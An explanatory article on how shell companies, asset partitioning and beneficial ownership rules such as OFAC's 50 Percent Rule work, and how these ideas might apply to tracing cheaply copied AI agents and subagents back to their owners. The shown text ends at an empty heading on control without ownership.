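# Shell companies and beneficial ownership rules as a model for controlling copied AI agents

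## What are shell companies, beneficial owners and copyable AI agents?

A shell company is a company with little or no business of its own. Its owner uses it to hold assets, make payments or avoid dealing with others directly. Because one company can own another, an owner can use a chain of them to become very hard to find. Many governments now therefore require companies to name their beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company, whatever name appears on its papers. AI agents are AI systems that plan and take actions towards a goal with little human supervision, and they pose a similar problem. A user can start one in seconds and run hundreds more beside it, and an outsider who deals with one may be unable to tell whose it is. Legal scholars have begun to respond by borrowing from company law, as in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026).

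### Companies and the people behind them

A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. It comes into existence when a public registry accepts its papers. In the UK, that registry is Companies House, which issues a certificate of incorporation confirming that the company legally exists, according to the government's guide *Set up a private limited company*. If a baker transfers her ovens to a company and keeps all its shares, the company owns the ovens and she owns only the shares. Her personal creditors cannot seize the ovens, though they may be able to take her shares.

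The separation also protects her in the other direction. Under limited liability, a company's owners normally lose only what they put into it, however much the company owes. Suppose ten people each put £10,000 into a business that fails owing £400,000, with £100,000 left in the bank. The creditors share the £100,000 and lose the other £300,000. Each investor loses £10,000, but none has to sell a house to pay the company's debts.

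The law grants this protection mainly to encourage investment. Someone who risks only a known sum can back a business without running it or checking whether the other shareholders could pay their share of a large loss. Shares also become easier to sell, since a buyer takes on no hidden debts. ACCA's *Companies House Update* (2025), a registry notice that the accountancy body passed on to its members, lists limited liability first among the benefits of registration, before easier credit and more flexible ways to raise capital. Creditors bear the cost. A bank can protect itself by charging more interest or asking the owner for a personal guarantee, but a pedestrian hit by the company's van had no chance to negotiate, and may have very little to claim if the owner has split the business among several companies.

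A company is a legal person, so it can own shares in other companies. A company that another company controls is called a subsidiary, and one that exists mainly to own shares is called a holding company. Many ordinary holding companies have no staff and sell nothing, so they are shells too.

Few owners do the paperwork alone. Formation agents are businesses that set up companies for customers. Rapid Formations, a British agent, advertises a ten-minute form and packages from £2.99 plus tax, on top of the state's fee. A more expensive package supplies an address in London's Covent Garden for customers who would rather not give their own. Some agents also keep a stock of ready-made "shelf" companies for buyers in a hurry. In the British Virgin Islands (BVI), a large offshore centre, customers must use a registered agent. Walkers' *BVI business companies as corporate vehicles for digital token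 issuers FAQs* (2025) describes how the agent checks who the client is, then signs and files the founding documents. According to the law firm Conyers Dill & Pearman, an ordinary company needs no prior approval from any BVI regulator, so a private firm paid by the client does the checking before the company exists.

A nominee is a person or firm that appears as a company's owner or director but acts for someone else. People may use nominees for convenience or privacy, or to hide who owns or controls the company.

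Most shell companies are lawful. Two manufacturers might share a factory by putting it in a company that does nothing else, and a family might hold a house through a company so that several heirs can own shares in it. Forming a company is also common. Wolters Kluwer's *Compliance update* (2026) counts about 2 million active business entities formed under Delaware law, and BVI News' *BVI records strongest first quarter for new companies in 4 years* reports 7,630 new BVI companies in the first three months of 2026. Neither figure separates shells from trading companies.

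### A small chain of ownership

Suppose Maria owns a storage business indirectly. She has put her money into a trust, an arrangement in which a trustee holds property for somebody else's benefit. Maria is the only person who benefits, and she has kept the power to dismiss the trustee. The trustee, a professional firm, holds all the shares in Northgate Holdings. Northgate Holdings holds all the shares in Northgate Storage, which owns the warehouse and employs the staff.

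| Step in the chain | Legal owner | Beneficial owner |
|---|---|---|
| The trust's property | The trustee firm | Maria |
| Northgate Holdings (holding company) | The trustee firm, as shareholder | Maria, through the trust |
| Northgate Storage (operating company) | Northgate Holdings, as shareholder | Maria, through the trust and the holding company |

Each company has a different legal owner, but Maria is the beneficial owner of both. A supplier with an unpaid bill who looks up the shareholder of Northgate Storage finds Northgate Holdings. If the supplier then looks up the shareholder of Northgate Holdings, they find the trustee firm. The search probably ends there unless the trustee identifies Maria or a register of beneficial owners lists her. Maria is the beneficial owner of the companies, not of the warehouse. The warehouse belongs to Northgate Storage, which is why Maria can walk away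 from the company's debts.

The concept of a beneficial owner comes from the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. The campaign group Tax Justice Network sums up the FATF's definition as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company, whether through a controlling share or by other means. Legal tests and thresholds vary, but control matters everywhere, as the group's example shows. John sets up Company A, which sets up and owns Company B. John then transfers his shares in A to B. The companies now own each other, and no human appears in the chain. John still runs the bank accounts, signs the contracts and makes the decisions, so he is the beneficial owner.

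### Models, instances and copies

An AI agent is built around a language model, which is a very large file of numbers, called weights, fixed during training. The file does nothing by itself. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own instructions and memory. Arbel and colleagues describe an instance as working from the user's request, a longer "system prompt" from the provider, and a set of stored memories and instructions for using tools.

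The model becomes an agent when software lets it act. The instance reads its instructions and writes a next step, such as a web search or a command to run. The surrounding software carries out that step and adds the result to the model's input. The instance then writes another step, and this repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. The principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, may see only the final answer.

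"Copying an agent" can therefore mean several things, because the agent has separable parts.

- **Weights.** With a commercial service the weights stay on the provider's machines, where one loaded set can serve a great many instances at once. A new instance needs no new file. With an open-weight model, anybody can download the file, duplicate it and run it on their own or rented computers.
- **Instructions.** These are text, and duplicating them costs practically nothing.
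- **Memory.** A new instance can start blank, or it can receive everything that the first one has stored.

An instance that gets all three starts out as a full duplicate of the original, but the two diverge as they read different things and do different work. Other instances may share only their weights. For example, a bank's customer-service agent and a swindler's agent can run on the same model. A victim can't learn from the model's name who sent the swindler's agent, and can learn little about the agent itself, because its instructions and memory may matter as much as its weights.

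Agents can also start other agents. *Subagents in the SDK*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines subagents as separate agent instances that a main agent can spawn to handle smaller tasks, several at a time if needed. According to the manual for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, each subagent has its own system prompt, tools, permissions and context window, which is the text a model can take in at once. The main agent hands over a task when it matches a subagent's description, so nobody has to request that particular instance. The subagent returns only the result. Its requests count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation, so the provider, at least, can see that they belong together.

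Most agents, like most shell companies, do routine, lawful work. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a programmer's agent sending subagents to trace how an existing program handles logins, or to find the shared code that formats dates. The number of subagents can still be large. Arbel and colleagues point to Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose maker advertises swarms of up to 100 subagents directed by one agent.

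### What a new company costs, and what a new agent costs

Delaware charges $110 to form a limited liability company (LLC), the usual small-business form in the United States, and $109 or more to form a corporation, according to the state's *Division of Corporations Fee Schedule* (2026). For an extra $50, the state will finish the filing by the next business day, or for an extra $1,000, within one hour of receipt.

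Under the fees that Companies House introduced on 1 February 2026, registering a company online in the UK costs £100 and usually takes less than 24 hours. Same-day registration costs £156 and is available only through filing software. The online fee was £12 until May 2024, according to SME Web's *Companies House to double incorporation fee from £50 to £100*, so it has risen about eightfold in under two years. Registration has also become less anonymous, because directors must verify their identity once and the application must name the people with significant control.

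Incorporating in the BVI costs more. The Virgin Islands Cabinet's *BVI Business Companies (Amendment of Schedule 1) (No. 2) Order, 2022* (2022) set the lowest incorporation fee at $550 and the fee for filing a register of directors at $100. The Virgin Islands Cabinet's *BVI Business Companies (Amendment of Schedule 1) Order, 2024* (2024) added $125 for filing beneficial ownership information and $50 for the first register of members. These fees total $825, not including the registered agent's charges.

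Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the example of an agent that runs a one-hour programming session on the Claude Opus 5.5 model. Anthropic charges for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, plus $0.08 for each hour that the session is running. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens. If the agent reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000, the hour costs $0.58. The same session on the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost about 9 cents, mostly for running time.

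| New actor | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware LLC | $110 | Next business day for $50 more; one hour for $1,000 more |
| UK private limited company | £100 | Usually within 24 hours |
| BVI business company | $825 in official fees | Usually within 24 hours, after identity checks that can take up to a week |
| Claude Opus 5.5 agent | $0.58 for an hour's work in Anthropic's example | Seconds |

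The Delaware fee would pay for about 190 of those Opus hours. A Delaware LLC also owes a yearly tax, which rose from $300 to $400 in August 2026, according to Maples Group's *Delaware House Bill 400 Introduces New Fee Changes*. An idle agent session incurs no charge for running time.

Arbel and colleagues write that starting a new instance is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. On price, that holds only for starting the instance. Sending Haiku 5.5 an instruction of 1,000 tokens costs a hundredth of a cent, roughly a millionth of Delaware's fee. The fee is hundreds of times the cost of an hour of useful work, or a little over a thousand times with the cheaper model. Speed may be the bigger difference. *Pricing & Limits*, an unofficial guide to Anthropic's hosted agents, gives a limit of 60 creation requests a minute for each customer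 organisation. If that figure is still right and each request starts one agent, a single customer could start as many agents in a little over two hours as the BVI formed companies in a quarter. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines is limited only by the hardware.

Companies and agents both let one person create many new actors cheaply, and Arbel and colleagues expect people to hide behind layers of agents much as they now hide behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries. But an instance can act at once, while a company does nothing until somebody acts for it. An instance also has no legal standing and owns nothing, whereas a company is a legal person that can own a bank account. Ownership rules depend on registration, because a company cannot exist until a registry has recorded it, which gives the state a chance to ask who is behind it. An instance starts without any registry.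 Ownership rules also supply only what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, a link back to a responsible human. They do not supply thick identity, a way to tell one agent from another as a lasting actor with its own goals.

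## How does splitting a business into many companies defeat liability?

An owner who divides one business among several companies decides how much property each creditor can reach. Lawyers call this asset partitioning. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006) note that limited liability is one form of it. Limited liability protects the owner's house from the company's creditors. Splitting the business also protects a van owned by one company from the creditors of another.

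### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a delivery business has 20 vans worth $50,000 each, $1 million in all, and no debts or insurance. One van causes an accident, and a court awards the victims $800,000. If a single company owns the fleet, it has to sell 16 vans to pay the victims in full. If the owner had instead put two vans in each of ten companies, only the company whose van caused the accident would be liable. Its two vans are worth $100,000, so the victims would get $100,000 of the $800,000, and the owner would keep the other nine companies and their 18 vans.

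The split also reduces the owner's incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose better brakes for the fleet would cost $5,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of this accident by one percentage point. To the single company, the brakes are worth 1% of $800,000, or $8,000 a year, so it buys them. The owner of the ten companies can lose only $100,000, so the same brakes are worth $1,000 a year and the owner doesn't buy them.

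| Companies | Assets in each | Victims receive | Victims go without | Yearly value of the brakes to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
| 2 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $5,000 |
| 10 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 | $1,000 |
| 20 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $750,000 | $500 |

With two companies the brakes only just pay for themselves. With three or more they do not.

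A person is "judgment-proof" if they cannot pay in full what a court says they owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how such people behave. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of damage the same as one that does $30,000, because they can lose only $30,000 either way. Let *x* be the cost of the care a business takes, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *L* the loss if it happens. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*L* is as small as possible. But an owner whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* can lose only *y*, so they minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. Each extra dollar of care reduces the chance of an accident by less than the one before, so this owner stops spending sooner than is best for society. Shavell proves that under strict liability, where the injurer pays however careful they were, care rises with assets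 and drops to zero when assets are low enough.

A negligence rule, under which only careless injurers pay, does better than strict liability. If the yearly chance of the accident is 6% without the new brakes, the owner of the ten companies would pay an average of $6,000 a year. Fitting the brakes saves $1,000 of that under strict liability but all of it under negligence, because an owner who has fitted them owes nothing. The brakes cost less than $6,000, so under negligence the owner would fit them. If the chance were 4%, the owner would skip the brakes under either rule.

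Besides weakening the incentive to take care, splitting can keep a business open when it does more harm than it earns. At an accident risk of 6% a year, the fleet does $48,000 of expected harm. If it earns $20,000 a year before accidents, a single company that had to pay for the harm would close. Split into ten companies, the fleet expects to pay only $6,000 and makes a profit of $14,000. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions in damage.

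Insurance could close the gap, but the owner of the ten companies has little reason to buy it. Cover for the full $800,000 would cost at least $48,000 a year, and seven-eighths of that would pay for losses that otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell shows that an owner who cares only about average costs will never buy such cover voluntarily. A cautious owner will buy it only if they have enough assets to protect.

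Splitting is cheap compared with the premium. At Delaware's prices, nine extra limited liability companies would cost $990 to form and $3,600 a year in tax, and splitting would save this owner $42,000 a year in expected payments.

An owner can also leave less in each company. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), note that when a company fails, a lender with a mortgage on its property is paid before accident victims. If each of the ten companies bought its vans with $80,000 of borrowed money, the victims would get $20,000. The owner may also dissolve a company before anybody sues. American states commonly let claimants pursue the shareholders of a dissolved company for three to five years, which is little help to somebody who falls ill twenty years after breathing in a chemical.

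### A New York taxi fleet

The best-known case about such a split is *Walkovszky v Carlton*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided in 1966. In 1962 a taxi hit John Walkovszky in New York City and severely injured him. The taxi belonged to Seon Cab Corporation, one of ten companies in which William Carlton held shares. Each company had two cabs and apparently carried only the insurance that the law required, $10,000 a cab. Walkovszky claimed that the ten companies shared financing, supplies, repairs, employees and a garage, and were really one business. He sued all ten, and also sued Carlton personally, arguing that the structure was a fraud on anyone the cabs might hit.

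Carlton asked the courts to dismiss the claim against him before trial, and the Court of Appeals agreed by five votes to two. Judge Fuld wrote for the majority that New York lets people form a company specifically to escape personal liability. A court can still "pierce the corporate veil", making shareholders pay a company's debts, if that is necessary to prevent fraud or achieve equity. But Walkovszky had combined two separate arguments. If Seon was a fragment of a larger business, the other companies in that business should pay. To reach Carlton's own property, Walkovszky had to show that Carlton was really trading for himself, for instance by moving his personal money in and out of the companies whenever it suited him. The complaint gave no such details.

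Fuld also considered the thousands of New York cab drivers who owned their cabs through companies and carried the minimum insurance. If few assets and minimum insurance were enough to make Carlton liable, the same rule would make all those drivers liable too. Ten such companies could not be a fraud if one was not, since the pedestrian's injuries are the same whoever owns the rest of the fleet. Fuld wrote that if the $10,000 minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it. The court left Walkovszky free to file a better complaint.

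Judge Keating dissented, joined by Judge Bergan. Keating thought the owners had deliberately given the companies too little capital and had drained their income ever since. The cabs were apparently mortgaged, and creditors could not reach the medallions, the valuable city taxi licences. Keating read the $10,000 insurance minimum as a way to provide some compensation to the victims of people who could afford no more. He saw no sign that the legislature meant it to shelter a business whose profits would have paid for better cover. He would have made active shareholders liable when a company serving the public had too little capital for accidents that were certain to happen, while still protecting owners whose companies had simply run into financial trouble.

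Other fleets were much larger. In *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958), a trial judge of the New York Supreme Court found that one family had 300 taxis in 150 companies, two to each. The company in that case had offered the injured plaintiff $3,500, and the judge complained that the owners had concealed their true assets from the public.

### Do protected owners take less care?

The Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* gave economists a chance to test this. The American law on toxic waste sites, known as CERCLA or Superfund, makes the "owners or operators" of a site pay to clean it up, but does not define an operator. When a subsidiary went bankrupt and left a contaminated site behind, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether its parent company had to pay. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Others held it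 liable only if ordinary company law allowed them to pierce the corporate veil. The Supreme Court ruled that, nationwide, a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting plant itself. Parents in the stricter regions gained protection, while little changed elsewhere.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared emissions from plants in the two kinds of region before and after the ruling, using what the plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1994 to 2003. The sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each, and the comparison controlled for differences between parents and between chemicals. A nationwide trend, such as a recession or a new technology, would affect both groups of plants, so a gap that opens between them after 1998 probably comes from the ruling.

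In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by about 5–9% relative to other plants. Some of the increase came from plants that had released nothing into the ground before. Plants with newly protected parents also made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their equipment and processes. Akey and Appel found no measurable change in output or employment.

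These results support Shavell's prediction about care but not his prediction about activity, since the protected plants polluted more without producing more. Akey and Appel's explanation is that cleanup and prevention costs are often fixed, so avoiding them does not make the next tonne of product cheaper. Pollution rose mainly at subsidiaries in weaker financial health, which fits the theory because a parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. An increase of only 5–9% suggests the plants still took considerable care. Other federal waste rules still applied to working plants, and solvent subsidiaries still had to pay to clean up their own pollution.

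*Bestfoods* changed the protection that existing corporate groups had. It is harder to establish whether liability drives businesses to split in the first place. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied diseases that appear many years after exposure to a dangerous substance. These diseases lead to very large damages and leave a company plenty of time to move the dangerous work elsewhere. Ringleb and Wiggins found that small firms in the United States formed noticeably faster in hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980 than the general trend would predict. They connect this to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s.

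Hansmann and Kraakman cite the study as strong support for their case, but they note that it does not separate subsidiaries of large groups from independent newcomers. A chemical company that moves its solvent work into a new subsidiary and a newcomer who opens a solvent business both add one small firm to the count. Alberini and Austin's *Accidents Waiting to Happen* gives another reason for caution. They found that state laws making polluters strictly liable reduced the number and severity of toxic releases. Small firms may have taken on the riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown.

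Some companies have stated their motives openly. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, Philip Morris created its holding company to insulate each business from the liabilities of the others. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil.

### What the law can do about it

Courts can pierce the veil, but a victim cannot count on it. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, write that piercing, like lightning, is "rare, severe, and unprincipled". Almost all the cases they knew of involved companies with a handful of shareholders. The tests are vague, and states apply them differently. In *Minton v. Cavaney*, a California case that Keating relied on, a girl drowned in a public swimming pool run by a company with no substantial assets. The court held one of the company's organisers personally liable,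 partly because the company's capital was trifling compared with the risks. Fuld's majority would not pierce for thin capital alone, so in New York an owner who kept tidy books and separate bank accounts had a good chance of avoiding personal liability, however little the company had.

Enterprise liability, the route Fuld left open against the other companies, treats companies that operate as one business as one debtor. In the van example, the ten companies would together owe the $800,000 and could pay it from their combined $1 million, leaving the owner's house untouched. New York courts had already moved partway toward this rule in an earlier taxi case, *Mangan*. Four companies owned the cabs, but the court held liable a fifth company that put its name on the doors and inspected, repaired and dispatched the cabs. Creditors would have recovered less from Carlton's companies, whose cabs were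 mortgaged and whose medallions could not be seized.

Easterbrook and Fischel object to courts routinely pooling the assets of a fleet split into many companies. They argue that only a firm that really owned one cab could then limit its liability to that cab's assets, which would give it lower costs than larger rivals. The trade would shift towards tiny firms, which tend to carry less insurance, and victims would be no better off.

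A legislature could instead require each company to hold a minimum amount of capital. For the van business, a minimum of $100,000 would change nothing, and a minimum of $800,000 would tie up $8 million across ten companies. Shavell objects that such a rule shuts out the wrong people. A chemical plant might be capable of several million dollars of damage, but have an expected damage of only $100,000 because accidents are rare. Somebody who would gladly pay that $100,000 may not have $2 million to set aside. Hansmann and Kraakman add that no single minimum suits every industry and size of firm, so legislators would set it to suit the smallest and safest firms.

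Compulsory insurance requires the owner to pay a premium rather than hold enough assets to cover a serious accident. If the law made the owner of the vans carry $800,000 of cover, and the insurer took $8,000 off the premium for better brakes, the owner would fit them no matter how many companies the business was split into. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weakens care when they cannot. A fully insured owner whose premium never changes has no financial reason to be careful, whereas an uninsured one at least risks losing the company's assets. New York did have compulsory insurance in 1966, but the required amount was far too small to cover a serious injury.

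Fraudulent transfer law lets creditors recover property that a debtor gave away to keep it from them, or sold for too little while unable to pay its debts. Walkovszky's lawyer complained that the owners had "milked" the cab companies. The court called the charge vague and premature, because Walkovszky could pursue wrongly distributed dividends and property only after winning a judgment against the company. Even then, creditors can recover only property that the company once had, so the law doesn't help them when an owner has never put more than $100,000 into the company and has taken nothing out.

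Several of these measures can work together, as Hansmann and Kraakman argue from the history of the hazardous waste trade. In the 1970s the trade consisted largely of small firms with almost no capital. A federal law of 1976 required minimum assets or insurance. CERCLA followed in 1980, and some courts used it to make parent companies, customers and even lenders pay for cleanups. The industry became one of fewer, larger firms with substantial capital of their own, though another scholar, Dent, thought the 1980 law had the opposite effect. Hansmann and Kraakman were writing seven years before *Bestfoods*, which reduced the pressure on parent companies.

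### Should shareholders pay accident victims?

Hansmann and Kraakman would abolish limited liability for torts (civil wrongs such as negligent injury). Lenders and suppliers would still have no claim on shareholders. If a company could not pay its accident victims, each shareholder would owe a share of the shortfall in proportion to their holding. After the van accident, someone with 5% of the liable company would owe 5% of the $700,000 shortfall, or $35,000. Companies would buy more insurance to protect their shareholders. A business that could afford neither the insurance nor the accidents would close, and Hansmann and Kraakman think it should, because its victims have been subsidising it.

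Easterbrook and Fischel defend limited liability mainly because it encourages investment. It spares investors the work of watching managers and one another, and it lets them spread their money over many companies. Without limited liability, they would risk everything they own in each company, so they would hold shares in only a few. Shares would also have no single market price, because richer buyers would expect to pay more toward the company's liabilities and would therefore value its shares less. Easterbrook and Fischel also think critics exaggerate the harm limited liability does. Managers do not want to lose their jobs in a bankruptcy, so companies often insure for more than their capital.

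Proportional liability answers part of Easterbrook and Fischel's case for limited liability, because each shareholder's bill would no longer depend on how rich the others were. They also acknowledge that their case is much weaker for a taxi fleet than for a company on the stock exchange. The owner of a small company usually runs it, so limited liability saves no monitoring of managers. A parent company can lose a subsidiary without any human investor facing an unlimited bill. If the subsidiary's managers also work for the parent, they keep their jobs when it fails and have less reason to insure. Hansmann and Kraakman expect that shareholders of listed companies would seldom have to pay under proportional liability.

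The two sides therefore nearly agree that parents and owner-managers most often deserve to pay. They disagree about whether a rule can single out those owners. Hansmann and Kraakman think owners would get around any cutoff. If parents were liable only for subsidiaries they owned outright, they would sell 5% of the shares to somebody else. If the cutoff were half, they would keep 49% and still control the company. Hansmann and Kraakman therefore want a rule that applies to all owners.

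Easterbrook and Fischel, like Judge Fuld, judge a split-up fleet against the one-cab firm, and conclude that a fleet owner who splits the business does nothing worse than a trade full of owner-drivers would. Hansmann and Kraakman would hold the owner-driver personally liable too. Their argument is more consistent, since a pedestrian with $800,000 of injuries needs the money whoever was driving. But their rule is harder to enforce, because an owner-driver may have nothing beyond the cab, in which case personal bankruptcy ends the claim.

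### Moving the claims after the harm

Carlton and his associates had split the fleet before the accident, whereas Johnson & Johnson tried to isolate claims that already existed. An estimated 90,000 women say the company's talc products gave them ovarian cancer. J&J says the products are safe and never contained asbestos. In 2024, according to The Texas Lawbook, it used a manoeuvre known as the Texas two-step. It created a Texas subsidiary, Red River Talc, to take on the liabilities, and the subsidiary then filed for bankruptcy with a plan to pay the women about $9 billion. The plan would have freed J&J from any further liability without J&J itself going bankrupt. Courts in New Jersey had thrown out two earlier talc bankruptcies, according to Bloomberg Government's *J&J’s Court-Shopping Win Highlights Irresistible Bankruptcy Tool*, and the US Justice Department wanted this one moved there.

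Judge Christopher Lopez in Houston kept the case and held a two-week trial. On 31 March 2025 he rejected the plan and dismissed the bankruptcy. The law firm Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson’s “Red River” Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025) attributes the ruling mainly to the Supreme Court's 2024 *Purdue Pharma* decision, which stops a bankruptcy plan from cancelling claims against anyone who is not bankrupt unless the claimants consent. Red River argued for an exception because its plan would pay the claims in full, but Lopez refused. He also found irregularities in the vote on the plan.

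Lopez did not object to the two-step itself. The Texas Lawbook reports that he rejected the argument that J&J had acted in bad faith and wrote that settling mass injury claims is a valid use of bankruptcy. Under his ruling, a parent can still move claims into a new company, but it cannot use that company's bankruptcy to escape them against the claimants' will.

Groups of the women asked Lopez to reconsider and restore the plan, as did Randi Ellis, who represented future claimants. Ellis argued that the dismissal would make it harder for them to recover anything. Lopez denied her request on 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Future Claims Rep for J&J Loses Bid to Revive Bankruptcy Plan* (2025).

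## How do nested companies hide owners and get round sanctions?

John Walkovszky knew that Carlton was the owner, though the court would not let him reach Carlton's own property. An owner who also hides their identity can avoid being sued at all, and can keep trading after a government has forbidden anyone to deal with them.

*Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) draws on 106 cases gathered by the FATF and the Egmont Group, a network of national units that analyse reports of suspicious payments. It describes three methods of hiding ownership, which many schemes combine: building complicated structures across several countries, putting other people between owners and their property, and faking the business itself with false loans, false invoices and misleading company names.

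### What an investigator runs into

Each country keeps its own company register, so an investigator has to trace a chain of companies one country at a time. If a British company belongs to one in the British Virgin Islands, the investigator has to request records there before learning that the next company is in Panama. If each request takes six months, tracing a chain through five countries takes two and a half years, while the owner can add a sixth company in a day or two. Any one of the countries can also end the search by failing to send a useful answer. If each has an 80% chance of sending one, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

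A nominee can hinder an investigation more than a missing name, because the search seems to have succeeded. The register lists a real person with a passport and an address. The real owner keeps control through private documents: a declaration that the nominee holds the shares for someone else, a power of attorney over the bank account, and sometimes a signed, undated resignation letter. The investigator has to get these from the owner or the agent, or work out from bank records who gives the orders.

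A shelf company is one that a formation agent set up years ago and left idle until a buyer came along, so its first directors and formation date have no connection to the buyer. Someone looking for companies formed just after a bribe or a sanctions order will overlook it, and a bank may mistake its age for a trading history.

Some trusts have no clear owner. Maria was easy to identify as the owner of hers because she alone benefited from it and could dismiss the trustee. In a discretionary trust, the trustee chooses which members of a group, such as a family's descendants, will receive anything, and no member has a definite share until the trustee decides. The person who supplied the property may still influence the trustee through a private letter of wishes. An investigator therefore has to identify everyone with a role in the trust, often without any public record that it exists.

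John's two companies own each other, so anyone who traces ownership from one shareholder to the next will go round in a circle. Circular ownership can also make an owner's stake look smaller than it is. Suppose John keeps 10% of Company A, Company B owns the other 90%, and A owns all of B. Let *a* be John's real share of A and *b* his real share of B. Then *a* = 0.10 + 0.90*b*, and *b* = *a*. Solving these gives *a* = 1, so John is entitled to everything. But A's list of shareholders shows him with 10%, below the 25% at which many countries require a company to report an owner. If he transfers his 10% to B, the equations reduce to *a* = *b*, which is true for any number, so only evidence of who runs the companies can identify him. British law generally forbids a subsidiary to own shares in its parent, but not every country does.

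### How often corrupt officials use companies

*The Puppet Masters* (Van der Does de Willebois, Halter and colleagues, 2011), a study for the World Bank and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, examined 213 cases of grand corruption (large-scale bribery and theft by senior officials) from 1980 to 2010. In 150 of them, or 70%, at least one company, trust or similar vehicle hid who owned the money. Those cases involved about $56.4 billion and 817 identified vehicles, more than five a case.

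The sample includes only schemes that investigators had at least partly uncovered, so it leaves out officials whose companies hid them completely. It also leaves out small bribes, which officials can simply take in cash. The 70% figure is therefore a good guide to large cases that came to light, but not to corruption in general.

Leaks show the trade from the perspective of the agents who sell the companies. In 2016 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the Panama Papers, based on 11.5 million files from a single Panamanian law firm, Mossack Fonseca. The files covered more than 214,000 offshore entities, but being listed in them is not evidence of a crime.

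Mossack Fonseca often did not know whom it was working for. In 2018 the ICIJ reported, from a later leak, that the firm could not identify the owners of more than 70% of its 28,500 active BVI companies, or of 75% of its 10,500 active Panamanian ones. It dealt mostly with banks, lawyers and other intermediaries, who dealt with the owners. An investigator who seized its files might therefore find only the name of another firm. An experiment in which researchers posed as customers and emailed thousands of company formation agents suggests that Mossack Fonseca was not unusually careless.

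### The 50 Percent Rule

Sanctions give owners another reason to hide. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of "blocked" people and organisations, whose property Americans must freeze and with whom they may not deal. The list would achieve little if a blocked person could carry on through an unlisted company. OFAC's *Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests in Property* defines property broadly to include indirect, future and contingent interests.

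OFAC therefore treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, whether or not its name is on the list. The Association of Certified Sanctions Specialists dates this 50 Percent Rule to 2008, with a revision in 2014. The revision concerned owners who each hold less than half. Since 13 August 2014 OFAC has added their stakes together, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* explains. If X and Y are both blocked and each owns 25% of a company, the company is blocked too, even if OFAC listed X over terrorism and Y over drugs. (A provider of AI agents could add up all the agents of one principal in much the same way.)

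Indirect stakes are harder to assess, and OFAC published five examples to show how they count. In each, X is the only blocked person at the start. The middle column shows X's share of the profits, calculated by multiplying the percentages along each ownership path and adding the results.

| Who owns what | X's multiplied stake | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of A; A owns 50% of B | 25% of B | B is blocked |
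| X owns 50% of A and 50% of B; A and B each own 25% of C | 25% of C | C is blocked |
| X owns 50% of A and 10% of B; A owns 40% of B | 30% of B | B is blocked |
| X owns 50% of A and 25% of B; A and B each own 25% of C | 18.75% of C | C is not blocked |
| X owns 25% of A and 25% of B; A and B each own 50% of C | 25% of C | C is not blocked |

X has the same 25% economic stake in three of these structures, but the rule covers only two of them. OFAC checks each company separately instead of multiplying stakes down the chain. If blocked persons own at least half of a company, it counts as blocked, and everything it owns counts in full at the next level. Otherwise, OFAC ignores its holdings. In the last example, X owns less than half of both A and B, so X does not count as owning any of C, as The National Law Review notes from the guidance.

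The cutoff is therefore sharp. If a blocked person owns 50% of the first of ten companies, and each company owns 50% of the next, the person's share of the last company's profits is about 0.1%, but the rule still covers that company. If the same person owns 49% of A, and A owns 50% of B, the rule covers neither company. Someone who owns 49% of each of two companies that each own half of C would receive 49% of C's profits but count as owning none of it.

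This makes some sense, because whoever holds half of A can often decide, or at least block, what A does with all of its shares in B. Multiplying the percentages would understate that power. The method is also practical, since a bank that knows A is blocked can judge B without working out anything further up the chain. But it can fail to give a clear answer when companies own each other in a circle. If John were blocked, Company A would be blocked only if B was, and B only if A was, so the arithmetic is consistent with both being blocked or neither.

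The examples do not settle every case with several sanctioned owners either. Suppose X and Y are both sanctioned. X owns half of one company, Y owns half of another, and each of those companies owns 25% of a third. The National Law Review's contributors expected OFAC to treat the third company as blocked, because the first two would both be blocked and together own half of it.

### Control without ownership

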